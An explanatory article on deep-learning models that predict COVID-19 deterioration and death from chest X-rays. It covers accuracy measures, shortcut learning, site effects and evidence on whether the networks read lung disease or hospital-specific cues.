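# Deep-learning models that predict COVID-19 outcomes from chest X-rays: accuracy, shortcut learning and site effects

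## The prediction task, the images and the measures of accuracy

A COVID-19 prognosis model is a program that estimates what will happen to a patient who already has the disease. From 2020 onwards, many research groups built such models from deep neural networks, which take a chest X-ray and return the probability that the patient will die, need a ventilator or go to intensive care. Some of these networks ranked patients by risk clearly better than chance, but it is much less clear why. They may have detected the damage that the virus does to the lungs, but an X-ray also contains signs of which hospital took it and of the patient's general condition, and either can also predict death.

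### What hospitals wanted to know

In the spring of 2020, emergency departments had to decide quickly which COVID-19 patients could go home, which needed a bed and which might soon need a ventilator, although doctors had known the disease for only a few months. Shamout, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients*, proposed a risk score to help with this triage at New York University's hospitals. They also intended it to warn bed managers of coming demand.

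Chest X-rays were a convenient input for prediction. Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, note that X-rays are cheap, that staff can wheel a portable unit to the bedside and clean it easily afterwards, and that the radiation dose is about 0.02 millisieverts, compared with 7 for a CT scan. Radiology societies advised against diagnosing COVID-19 from images alone, but they accepted imaging for patients at risk of getting worse and for triage where resources were short. Many patients had an X-ray anyway, so a model that used it would require no new test.

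Most models received a frontal X-ray taken early in the hospital stay. In *Automated diagnosis and prognosis of COVID-19 pneumonia from initial ER chest X-rays*, Chamberlin, Aquino and colleagues (2022) used each patient's first emergency-room X-ray. The predicted outcome varied more between studies. In *Predicting Mechanical Ventilation and Mortality in COVID-19 Using Radiomics and Deep Learning*, Bae, Kapse and colleagues (2021) predicted mechanical ventilation and death. Shamout and colleagues predicted "deterioration", which they defined as intubation (a breathing tube in the windpipe), admission to intensive care or death in hospital, whichever came first. Their model gave separate probabilities of deterioration within 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours.

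The team excluded 6,260 X-ray exams taken after the patient had deteriorated, and another 187 from patients who already had a breathing tube. Otherwise, a network could "predict" intubation by detecting the tube. A harder problem to fix is that intubation and intensive care, unlike death, are also decisions, which depend on the doctors, the local rules and the number of free beds. A network that learns to predict them therefore learns something about local practice as well as about the disease.

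### Detection is a different task

A detection model predicts whether a patient has COVID-19. Detection models were far more common than prognosis models. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched the literature up to early October 2020 and reviewed 61 papers in detail. Twenty-two described models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Eighteen dealt with prognosis, of which four used chest X-rays and fourteen used CT scans.

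The best-known evidence that networks rely on irrelevant features of the image comes from models that detect COVID-19, and it does not automatically apply to models that predict outcomes. Many detection datasets took their COVID-19 patients from one source and their comparison patients from another. Roberts and colleagues found adults with COVID-19 being compared with children without it. A model can then identify the COVID-19 patients from anything that differs between the two sources, including the size of the ribcage.

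In a prognosis dataset, every patient has COVID-19, and those who die have often passed through the same emergency department as those who live. This removes the crudest form of shortcut learning, but another remains because hospitals X-ray their sickest patients differently from the rest.

### What a chest X-ray shows besides lungs

In the standard chest X-ray, the posteroanterior (PA) projection, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. A patient who cannot stand sits or lies with the plate behind the back, and the beam passes from front to back. This is the anteroposterior (AP) projection. Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* that the heart looks larger than it is in AP images, and that the lungs may hold less air. Staff also often mark the patient's posture on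 the image, with labels such as "AP", "sitting" or "supine" (lying face up). In the British national collection that Aslani and colleagues studied, which drew on 52 hospitals, 71% of the frontal images were AP.

A patient's posture during an X-ray is a good indication of how ill they are. In the public collection that Cohen and colleagues assembled from journals and teaching websites, 53 of the PA images with a known intensive care outcome came from patients who were admitted to intensive care at some point, and 67 came from patients who were not. The counts were 89 and 11 for AP images of patients lying down, and 58 and 6 for other AP images. These counts don't measure patients' risk of admission, because they count images rather than patients, some images show pneumonias other than COVID-19, and some were taken during the intensive care stay itself. Still, a rule that used only the projection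 and ignored the lungs would have sorted the images in this collection rather well.

Most images in the British collection had text in their borders. Radiographers also mark left or right with a letter or metal token, called a laterality marker, whose style varies between hospitals. Breathing tubes and chest drains can also appear in the images.

The X-ray machine leaves traces in an image's contrast, sharpness and noise. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied the detection of collapsed lungs, not COVID-19, using images from one Spanish hospital that had machines from two manufacturers. In their training data, 219 of 34,439 images from the first manufacturer's machines showed a collapsed lung, compared with 29 of 34,683 from the second's, so the condition was more than seven times as common in images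 from the first. Images from the second manufacturer's machines also had an "R" in the corner.

Researchers usually try to even out such differences. Shamout and colleagues cropped and rescaled their images and normalised the pixel values, but still warned that their models might have overfitted to New York University's patients and devices. Covering up the visible marks would not rule out shortcuts either, because neural networks can use cues in medical images that people do not notice, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes.

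### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients with COVID-19, of whom 40 die, and a model gives each patient a risk score on arrival. Pairing each patient who died with each patient who survived gives 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs. If the patient who died has the higher score in 5,120 of them, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 5,120 / 6,400 = 0.80. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

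The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. To act on a score, doctors need a threshold above which the model flags a patient as high risk. Suppose that at some threshold the model flags 30 of the 40 patients who die and leaves 120 of the 160 survivors unflagged. Its sensitivity, the share of patients who die that it flags, is 75%. Its specificity, the share of survivors that it leaves unflagged, is also 75%. A lower threshold would flag more of the patients who die, but also more of the survivors.

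A doctor looking at a flagged patient wants a different number, the chance that this patient will die. That is the positive predictive value. Here the model has flagged 30 patients who die and 40 who do not, so the value is 30 / 70, or 43%. Now take the same model, with the same threshold, to hospitals where fewer patients die:

| Deaths among 200 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged and died | Flagged and survived | Positive predictive value |
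|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 75% | 75% | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 20 (10%) | 75% | 75% | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| 8 (4%) | 75% | 75% | 6 | 48 | 11% |

The model has not changed, but there are fewer deaths to find and more survivors to flag by mistake. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula, in which "prevalence" is the share of patients with the outcome:

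positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The share of exams followed by deterioration can change this much within a few months in the same hospital group. In the test data of Shamout and colleagues, deterioration within 96 hours followed 156 of 770 exams (20%). When the team ran an early version of the system silently in the hospital from late May to late June 2020, it followed 38 of 375 (10%). The first two rows of the table differ by the same amount.

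The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* points out that they are independent of prevalence only if nothing except the patient's true status affects the test result. A model whose score rises whenever the image is AP doesn't meet this condition. At a hospital that X-rays nearly everyone in bed, it will flag more of the survivors, and its specificity will drop.

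Calibration, the remaining measure, is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, for example, 10 in 100 should have the event (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). If the invented model gives an average risk of 20% and is moved to the hospital where 10% of patients die, it will predict about 40 deaths among 200 patients when 20 occur, provided the patients' X-rays look similar. Its AUC could still be 0.80, because doubling every patient's predicted risk doesn't change their ranking.

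A good AUC therefore cannot show that a model is fit to use. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that no AUC threshold separates useful models from the rest, because the AUC ignores how much harm each kind of mistake does. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a newer network that other researchers had pretrained on large chest X-ray collections. It detected an enlarged heart with an AUC of 0.905, but its probabilities were overconfident.

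### How a network learns from few patients

A convolutional neural network takes an image as a grid of pixel brightnesses. Small filters slide across the grid, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares that number with the known outcome and adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole dataset many times, and the network can learn to use any pattern that reduces the error, whether it appears in the lungs or in a corner of the image.

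A few thousand patients are few for training a network with so many weights, so researchers usually train it on another task first. Shamout and colleagues first trained their network to recognise fourteen common chest findings in ChestX-ray14, a public set of more than 100,000 X-rays from before the pandemic. They then replaced the last layer and continued training the whole network on 2,943 COVID-19 patients. This pretraining slightly raised the AUC for deterioration within 96 hours, from 0.708 with random starting weights to 0.738. Pretraining on ordinary photographs gave 0.737, which suggests that the benefit depended little on learning from chest X-rays. With an eighth of the COVID-19 data, the AUC fell to 0.695. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% interval around 0.738 runs from about 0.69 to 0.78.

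Cohen and colleagues had far less data. They kept a pretrained network unchanged and fitted a simple statistical model with 19 parameters to its outputs for 18 chest findings. To predict admission to intensive care, they had 17 examples of patients who were admitted and 27 of patients who were not. They trained on images from some continents and tested on images from another. The simple model reached an average AUC of 0.81, while a network with about five million parameters that learned directly from the pixels scored 0.40, worse than guessing. For survival, they had 46 survivors and 7 deaths, and no method scored above 0.55.

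A sample as small as seven deaths also makes shortcut learning more likely. Lung damage takes many forms, and seven cases will show only a few of them. A letter in the corner of the X-ray looks the same every time, so a model can learn it from a handful of examples. If five of the seven deaths happen to come from one hospital, that hospital's marker predicts death in this dataset more consistently than any shadow on the lungs.

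### Shortcuts, and three answers

A feature like that marker is a shortcut. It predicts the label in one dataset but has no reliable link to the disease, so it may fail on other data. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

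The example shows how shortcuts differ from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises chance details of its training set and does badly on any new case. A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well in internal validation, the test on held-out patients from the training hospitals, because those patients' images contain the same shortcut. External validation, on patients from other hospitals, is needed to expose the problem, but 47 of the 61 papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, across both tasks, had internal validation only. Geirhos and colleagues stress that even very large datasets contain shortcuts, because adding more images does not average out a bias in how people collect them.

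*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes shortcuts as correlations that predict the label in training but have no causal relation to the task. A hospital's marker fits that description. In prognosis, the AP projection fits it less well, since severe illness is often the reason a patient is X-rayed lying down. The projection is therefore linked to the outcome, but the link depends on staff habits, which differ between hospitals.

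Prognosis models are meant to respond to the extent and pattern of the pneumonia, perhaps including patterns that radiologists have not yet tied to outcomes. If they do, their accuracy should largely hold at a new hospital. One early result casts some doubt on this. When Cohen and colleagues predicted intensive care from only the four findings most typical of pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.55, and they suggested that the predictions might depend on features unrelated to pneumonia. The result is based on 44 examples, so it is weak evidence at most.

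A network could also identify the hospital from a marker or from the contrast of its machines, and base its predictions on that hospital's death rate. This would be a site effect, a difference that comes from where the data were collected. Death rates differ between hospitals, partly because of treatment and partly because of case mix, the make-up of their patients by age, illness and severity. A network that had learned nothing else would look accurate on pooled data, but its AUC within any single hospital would be near 0.5 because it could not tell patients there apart.

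The networks' predictions may instead depend on the patient's general condition and the care already under way, as shown by heart size, posture, tubes and signs of age. In *Validation of a deep learning, value-based care model to predict mortality*, Pyrros, Rodriguez Fernandez and colleagues (2022) aimed to predict both death and comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) from the radiographs of people with COVID-19. Predictions based on such features might remain fairly accurate at other hospitals and still be of little use, because the doctor at the bedside already knows, for example, that the patient is 85 and cannot stand.

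## The view that the models read lung disease

Researchers who trust prognosis models argue that COVID-19 visibly damages the lungs, that patients with more damage do worse, and that a neural network can measure the damage. If they are right, a network can predict who will deteriorate without relying on hospital markers or signs of old age. Good evidence supports each of these claims, although the damage visible on arrival predicts death only modestly.

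### Grading the lungs by eye

Healthy lungs are full of air and look dark on an X-ray. *Diagnosing COVID-19 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures* (2025) explains that in COVID-19 pneumonia, fluid builds up and blocks part of the beam, so the diseased areas look cloudy or white. Radiologists call these areas opacities and have several ways to score them numerically.

The Brixia score comes from the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia, northern Italy. A radiologist divides each lung into an upper, middle and lower zone and grades each of the six zones from 0 to 3. A 0 means no abnormality, and a 1 means changes only in the interstitium, the tissue between the air sacs. A 2 or 3 means that the disease has also reached the air sacs, with interstitial changes predominating in a 2 and air-sac changes in a 3. The six grades add up to a score from 0 to 18.

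According to *Automatic scoring of COVID-19 severity in X-ray imaging*, Warren and colleagues introduced the RALE score (Radiographic Assessment of Lung Edema) in 2018 for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure in which fluid fills the air sacs. The radiologist divides the image into four quadrants, grades how much of each quadrant the opacity covers (0 to 4) and how dense it is (1 to 3), and multiplies the two grades. If dense opacity covers 60% of a quadrant, that quadrant scores 3 × 3 = 9. The RALE score is the sum of the four products, with a maximum of 48.

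Maroldi, Rondi and colleagues (2020), in *Which role for chest x-ray score in predicting the outcome*, compared the Brixia scores of 953 patients in Brescia with their outcomes. The median of patients' highest scores in hospital was 12 among the 276 who died and 8 among the 677 who left hospital alive. In a statistical model that also included age and sex, each extra point multiplied the odds of death by 1.25, so the four-point gap between the medians multiplies them by about 2.4. Age mattered more, since each year multiplied the odds by 1.13 and the 15-year gap between the groups' median ages therefore multiplies them by about 6.

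In the emergency department, however, a model has only the first X-ray, not the worst one. Among the 429 patients with several X-rays, the median score on admission was 9 in those who later died and 8 in those who were discharged alive. On the last X-ray, the medians were 12 and 7, so most of the difference appeared during the stay. Brescia was admitting mainly the most severely ill patients at the time, which may have narrowed the gap on admission. The study also did not account for patients' other illnesses.

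The same score can also mean different things in different places. Maroldi and colleagues treated a patient's highest score as a sign of a worse outcome if it was above 9, while a Romanian study, *Prognostic Value of the Brixia Radiological Score in COVID-19 Patients*, recommends prioritizing patients who score above 5 for intensive care.

### Networks that grade the lungs

In *BS-Net*, Signoroni, Savardi and colleagues (2020) built a network that outputs the Brixia score. They argue that X-rays are better suited to scoring severity than to detecting COVID-19, because a patient with COVID-19 can have a normal X-ray and other diseases can cause similar opacities. This kind of model grades the severity of lung disease, and researchers still have to check whether the grade predicts the outcome.

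BS-Net first outlines the lungs, which it learned to do from about 1,000 other X-rays with known lung outlines. It then rotates, shifts and zooms its internal representation of the image until the lungs sit in a standard position, cuts out the six Brixia zones and grades each one. The team trained it on 3,311 X-rays and kept others for testing, all taken in one month at the Brescia hospital. The X-rays showed patients standing and lying down, with and without life support, and 87% of the images were AP.

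Radiologists disagree about such scores, so the team asked four more radiologists to grade 150 of the test images and derived a consensus. The network's scores were closer to the consensus than those of individual radiologists.

Other groups obtained reasonable agreement with radiologists using less specialised designs. The model in *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020) used a network pretrained on X-rays from patients without COVID-19. Its scores for the extent of disease differed from the radiologists' by an average of 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 8. In *COVID-Net S* (Wong, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the networks' scores accounted for about 66% of the variation in radiologists' scores for extent and 64% for density. Chamberlin and colleagues compared a Siemens network with three chest radiologists who estimated the diseased share of the lungs.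 The intraclass correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that all the scores were identical. Half the patients in that study did not have COVID-19, because it covered detection as well as prognosis.

### The 697 patients in Milan

*Initial chest radiographs and artificial intelligence (AI) predict clinical outcomes* (Mushtaq, Pennella and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network's grade of a patient's lungs on arrival predicts the patient's outcome. The study followed 697 patients with COVID-19 who came to the emergency department of a Milan hospital between late February and early April 2020. By early May, 133 had died. "Critical COVID-19", defined as admission to intensive care or death without admission there, affected 179 patients.

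The software was qXR, a commercial product from Qure.ai. Its developers had trained it on 2.3 million chest X-rays to find abnormalities that radiologists had mentioned in their reports, and had then tuned it on images from people with and without COVID-19. For this study, it calculated the percentage of pixels in each lung that showed opacity or consolidation (lung tissue in which fluid has replaced the air), then averaged the two percentages to give a score. For example, a patient with 34% of one lung and 9% of the other involved scored 21.5. Two experienced radiologists gave the same X-rays a RALE score, knowing only that the patients had COVID-19.

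The software and the radiologists predicted outcomes about equally well:

| | Software score | RALE score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for death | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUC for critical COVID-19 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cutoff for high risk | 30 or more | 12 or more |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 2.60 (1.69–3.99) | 2.35 (1.63–3.39) |
| Hazard ratio for critical COVID-19 (95% interval) | 3.40 (2.35–4.94) | 2.87 (2.10–3.91) |

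A hazard ratio of 2.60 means that, at any given time, patients with a software score of 30 or more were dying at 2.6 times the rate of patients below 30 with the same age, sex and recorded illnesses. Both scores were statistically independent predictors, meaning they added information beyond those factors. The team chose the cutoffs to fit deaths in these same patients, which tends to exaggerate the association. But the software score was also associated with outcomes when no cutoff was used. Each 21-point increase (one standard deviation) had a hazard ratio of 1.61 for death and 2.13 for critical COVID-19.

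The software score's link to blood oxygen is further evidence that it measures lung disease. Patients with higher scores had less oxygen in their blood relative to the oxygen they were breathing in (correlation −0.48). These patients all came from a single emergency department, so a hospital's laterality marker would not produce that relationship.

Death was harder to predict, with an AUC of only 0.66. The cutoff of 30 flagged 77% of the patients who died, but also 41% of those who did not. Predictions of critical COVID-19 may have been better partly because doctors could see the same opacities when they chose patients for intensive care. Of the 133 patients who died, 99 never went to intensive care.

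Ebrahimian, Homayounieh and colleagues (2021) made the same kind of comparison in *Artificial intelligence matches subjective severity assessment of pneumonia*, using 1,367 X-rays from 405 patients in the United States and South Korea. The software matched RALE at predicting patients' outcomes and their need for a ventilator. The team included Qure.ai staff.

### Training on the outcome itself

A severity score can capture only what radiologists already know to look for. Doctors had a limited understanding of which lung patterns precede a decline, so Shamout and colleagues trained a network directly on outcomes so that it could find the relevant patterns itself. Their New York system predicts deterioration within 24 to 96 hours.

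The COVID-GMIC network processes an X-ray in two passes. The first covers the whole image at coarse resolution and produces a map for each time window, with a value between 0 and 1 at each location for its contribution to the prediction. The second processes the six most informative patches in fine detail and gives each a weight. A final layer combines the whole-image information with the weighted patch information to produce the four probabilities. During training, a penalty on the maps keeps most locations near zero so that the prediction depends on few regions, but the design doesn't require those regions to be in the lungs.

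The training set contained 5,617 images. The test set contained 832 images from 718 other patients, all taken in the emergency department. The AUC rose from 0.695 for deterioration within 24 hours to 0.738 within 96 hours. Combining the X-ray model with a second model that used clinical data gave an AUC of 0.786 at 96 hours.

DenseNet-121, a standard network, did almost as well (AUC 0.736 at 96 hours) on images shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels instead of 1,024 × 1,024. This suggests that most of the useful information is coarse. Widespread opacity would still be visible at the lower resolution, but so would an enlarged heart or a slumped posture.

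The researchers also asked two chest radiologists, with 3 and 17 years of experience, to estimate the risk of deterioration from 200 of the test X-rays, half of them from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours. For predicting deterioration within 96 hours, the network's AUC was 0.808 (95% interval 0.75–0.87), compared with 0.740 (0.67–0.81) and 0.713 (0.65–0.79) for the radiologists. At 24 hours, the network and the radiologists performed similarly. Shamout and colleagues suggest that the network did better at 96 hours because radiologists know how to judge the severity of lung disease but not yet which patterns predict a decline. They may be right, but a network that used signs outside the lungs could also outperform the radiologists. The intervals also overlap, and radiologists do not normally make such forecasts.

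A variant of the network estimates how risk develops over time. It divides the period after the X-ray at eight points, from 3 to 192 hours, and estimates the chance of deterioration in each interval for a patient who has not yet deteriorated. If those chances were 5% in the first interval and 10% in the second, the total risk by the end of the second would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. In 71% of pairs of patients who both deteriorated, the patient with the higher predicted risk at 96 hours deteriorated earlier.

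The amount of lung damage does not by itself determine when a patient deteriorates. Shamout and colleagues show the X-ray of a 74-year-old man who needed a breathing tube after 24 hours, although his lungs looked less diseased than those of two patients who deteriorated after 48 and 72 hours. Supporters of the lung-disease view can reply that the type and location of the damage also matter, and that the models were trained on outcomes so that they would learn such patterns. But when a network is trained on cases like this one, it can also improve its predictions by using age or frailty.

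The early version that ran at the hospital without affecting care consisted of 15 DenseNet-121 networks that used only X-rays. Its AUC for deterioration within 96 hours was 0.717 (0.622–0.801), against 0.748 (0.708–0.790) in the earlier test on stored data. The patients had changed between the two tests. Admission to intensive care now made up 66% of adverse events, whereas death had been the most common event in the stored test data. Accuracy fell only slightly despite this change, which mildly supports the view that the models read lung disease, but the estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 38 cases of deterioration. The trial also took place in the same hospital system, so any shortcut based on its equipment or practices could still have worked.

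### Pretraining without labels

The first New York network began with pretraining on labelled chest findings. Sriram, Muckley and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Prognosis via Self-Supervised Representation Learning and Multi-Image Prediction*, tried to learn more general features by pretraining without labels. The team, from Facebook AI Research and New York University, used a method called momentum contrast, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image:

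1. The program takes an X-ray from a large collection and makes two copies, altering each at random. It may crop the copy, flip it, blur it or add noise.
2. One copy goes through a network called the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers, its representation. The other goes through a second network, the momentum encoder, which does the same.
3. The program compares the first representation with a queue of 65,536 stored ones. One is the representation of the other copy, and the rest come from different images.
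4. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder so that the matching representation becomes more similar to the first and the others become less similar.
5. The momentum encoder then changes slightly in the direction of the encoder. Because it changes slowly, representations that entered the queue at different times remain comparable.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

loss = −log [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / τ) ]

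Here q is the representation of the first copy, k₊ is the matching representation, and the sum runs over all the representations in the queue. The dot product q · k measures similarity, and the setting τ controls how much differences in similarity count. The fraction works like a probability of picking the right match. When the fraction is 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and when it is 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

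For the main comparison, the team pretrained on 377,110 X-rays taken at a Boston hospital before the pandemic, then added a layer that predicts deterioration and trained on the New York patients. The table compares the results with those of the first system on the same test patients. For each kind of pretraining, it shows the best of three ways of fine-tuning, with 95% intervals.

| Deterioration within | Shamout and colleagues | Sriram and colleagues, pretraining with labels | Sriram and colleagues, momentum contrast |
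|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.695 (0.636–0.763) | 0.672 (0.610–0.739) | 0.691 (0.627–0.748) |
| 48 hours | 0.716 (0.666–0.771) | 0.697 (0.639–0.754) | 0.719 (0.659–0.769) |
| 72 hours | 0.717 (0.668–0.773) | 0.687 (0.631–0.737) | 0.726 (0.677–0.774) |
| 96 hours | 0.738 (0.695–0.785) | 0.703 (0.658–0.748) | 0.742 (0.696–0.785) |

The increase from 0.703 to 0.742 at 96 hours was a gain over the team's own baseline. It was statistically significant because the team compared the two models on the same patients. The first system had already reached 0.738 with labelled pretraining, helped by averaging several models, so momentum contrast hardly improved on the best earlier result.

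Even when the team kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only the last layer on COVID-19 patients, the AUC at 96 hours was 0.730. Features that the network had learned before the pandemic, without any diagnoses, were nearly sufficient. These may well include opacity, which many other diseases cause, but pretraining favors any feature that helps distinguish one X-ray from another, including body shape, tubes and markers. Random cropping reduces the network's dependence on any one corner of the image, and the team also evened out the brightness values, but neither step restricts the network to the lungs.

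A second experiment gives the lung-disease view some support. Sriram and colleagues also predicted which patients would soon need more oxygen than a nasal tube can deliver, which is a more direct consequence of failing lungs than admission to intensive care. Pretraining with labelled chest findings did about as well as momentum contrast on this task, except at 24 hours, when momentum contrast scored 0.765 against 0.749. The researchers suggest that visible lung findings may matter more for oxygen needs than for the other adverse events. If so, networks that predict those events must also use other information. However, the oxygen experiment did not exclude patients who had already deteriorated, so some images may have shown the treatment.

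The team's final model used a series of X-rays from each patient and the time each was taken. On a different set of test patients, it predicted deterioration within 96 hours with an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.768 for a model that used single images. Radiologists had said that the change between images was important. A hospital's marker would usually stay the same throughout a series, but posture and equipment can change. When two radiologists assessed 200 of these series for comparison, they noticed breathing-support devices in some images. The team found that some of these patients had no intubation on record and that others had one recorded only later. The training data probably included such images too, so the model may sometimes have "predicted" an event that had already happened.

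### Why a score leaves less room for shortcuts

Two patients with equally diseased lungs, one aged 40 and the other 85, should get the same Brixia score, but the older one is much more likely to die. A network trained to predict death makes fewer errors if it detects signs of age or of a hospital with a high death rate. A network trained to predict Brixia scores gains nothing from either once it has measured the lungs accurately, because the radiologist's score depends on the lungs. This is the main reason to take the Milan result as evidence about lung disease. The software was trained to find abnormalities, and the study used it to measure opacity, not to predict who would die.

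The argument holds only if the network measures the lungs accurately, and no network does. If its estimate of the opacity in an image is imprecise, any feature that tends to accompany opacity, such as the AP projection, will improve that estimate.

In a hypothetical dataset, half of the patients stand and have an average severity score of 4, the other half lie down and average 10, and the standard deviation within each group is 4. A model that detected only posture, and output 4 or 10 accordingly, would explain 36% of the variation in the scores without measuring the lungs. If 87% of the patients were lying down, as the share of AP images in Brescia might suggest, it would explain about 20%. Good agreement with radiologists can therefore come partly from a shortcut, though the agreement that Wong and colleagues found, about 66%, would be hard to reach in this way alone.

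The labels can be biased as well. In Brescia, the radiologist on duty scored each image as part of routine care, and may have given the same haze a higher score when a breathing tube was visible. A network trained on such scores would learn to score images with tubes higher too.

In the Milan study, the software made two clear mistakes. It gave one patient a score of 46 because it treated dense breast tissue as lung opacity, while the radiologists' RALE score was in the lowest quarter. It gave another patient 44.5 because of a large pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung rather than in it. These were the only two patients whose scores fell in the top quarter on one scale and the bottom quarter on the other, so gross errors were rare. Smaller errors would be harder to notice. For example, lungs that hold less air when a patient lies down may look denser, which could raise the software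 score slightly. The study adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses but not for projection, and 85% of its images were AP.

Signoroni and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by excluding anatomy outside the lungs from the calculation. One version of BS-Net multiplies its features by the lung outline, which sets everything outside close to zero. This should remove a letter in the corner of the image, but it cannot remove a tube that crosses the lungs or the contrast of a particular machine. Some information from just outside the outline can also remain, because each feature summarises a small area of the image.

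The severity studies also don't establish what networks trained on outcomes rely on. In Milan, opacity alone predicted critical COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.77, while the New York networks reached about 0.74 for a similar outcome. The hospitals and time windows differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that lung damage could account for all of the New York networks' accuracy. Those networks could still have used other features, because they received the whole image and their training rewarded any feature that predicted deterioration.

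## The view that the models read the hospital and its equipment

Experiments leave little doubt that networks can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and use that hospital's disease rate to make predictions, and many early COVID-19 models almost certainly did. But those experiments all concern the detection of pneumonia, COVID-19 or other conditions. Data from six Italian hospitals help to show whether the same mechanism could also explain the accuracy of prognosis models.

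### Telling hospitals apart

The central study predates the pandemic and is about detecting ordinary pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from the Indiana University network.

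The team trained networks to detect pneumonia and another to identify the institution an X-ray came from. On test images, the latter correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

Laterality markers helped the network identify the hospital, but they weren't necessary. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the network was using small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

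Departments within one hospital can differ in the same way. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers found out why when they looked through the images afterwards. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of images against 32.8%), so even within a single hospital's dataset, a network can improve its pneumonia predictions by recognising the machine.

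Later work suggests that cleaning the images does not remove these traces. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the images the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs and put black patches over the top corners. A standard network still identified the correct collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did equally well when the researchers blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels near them.

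The network still reached about 89% when given only outlines of the organs. An outline contains no contrast, noise or text, so the network must have used the organs' shape and position. These depend on the patients' age, build and posture, so part of what distinguishes a hospital's images is its mix of patients rather than its equipment.

### Using the hospital to predict pneumonia

Recognising the hospital helps a model predict a condition only if the condition's rate differs between hospitals. In the data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, many of them too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labels differed too, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it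 only as a possibility.

With rates this far apart, a rule that ignores what the images show and gives every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one has an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' pooled test images. About 92% of the pooled images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Because the rule uses only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is about (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

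A network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 among Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 among NIH's. A network trained only on Mount Sinai's images scored 0.802 on that hospital's patients, and one trained only on NIH's images scored 0.750 on NIH's patients. Pooling the data therefore barely helped the network tell patients apart within a hospital, and the higher pooled AUC came largely from telling the hospitals apart. The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had contributed no training data.

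Zech and colleagues then tested the mechanism directly. They assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. Only the split between the two hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
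| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

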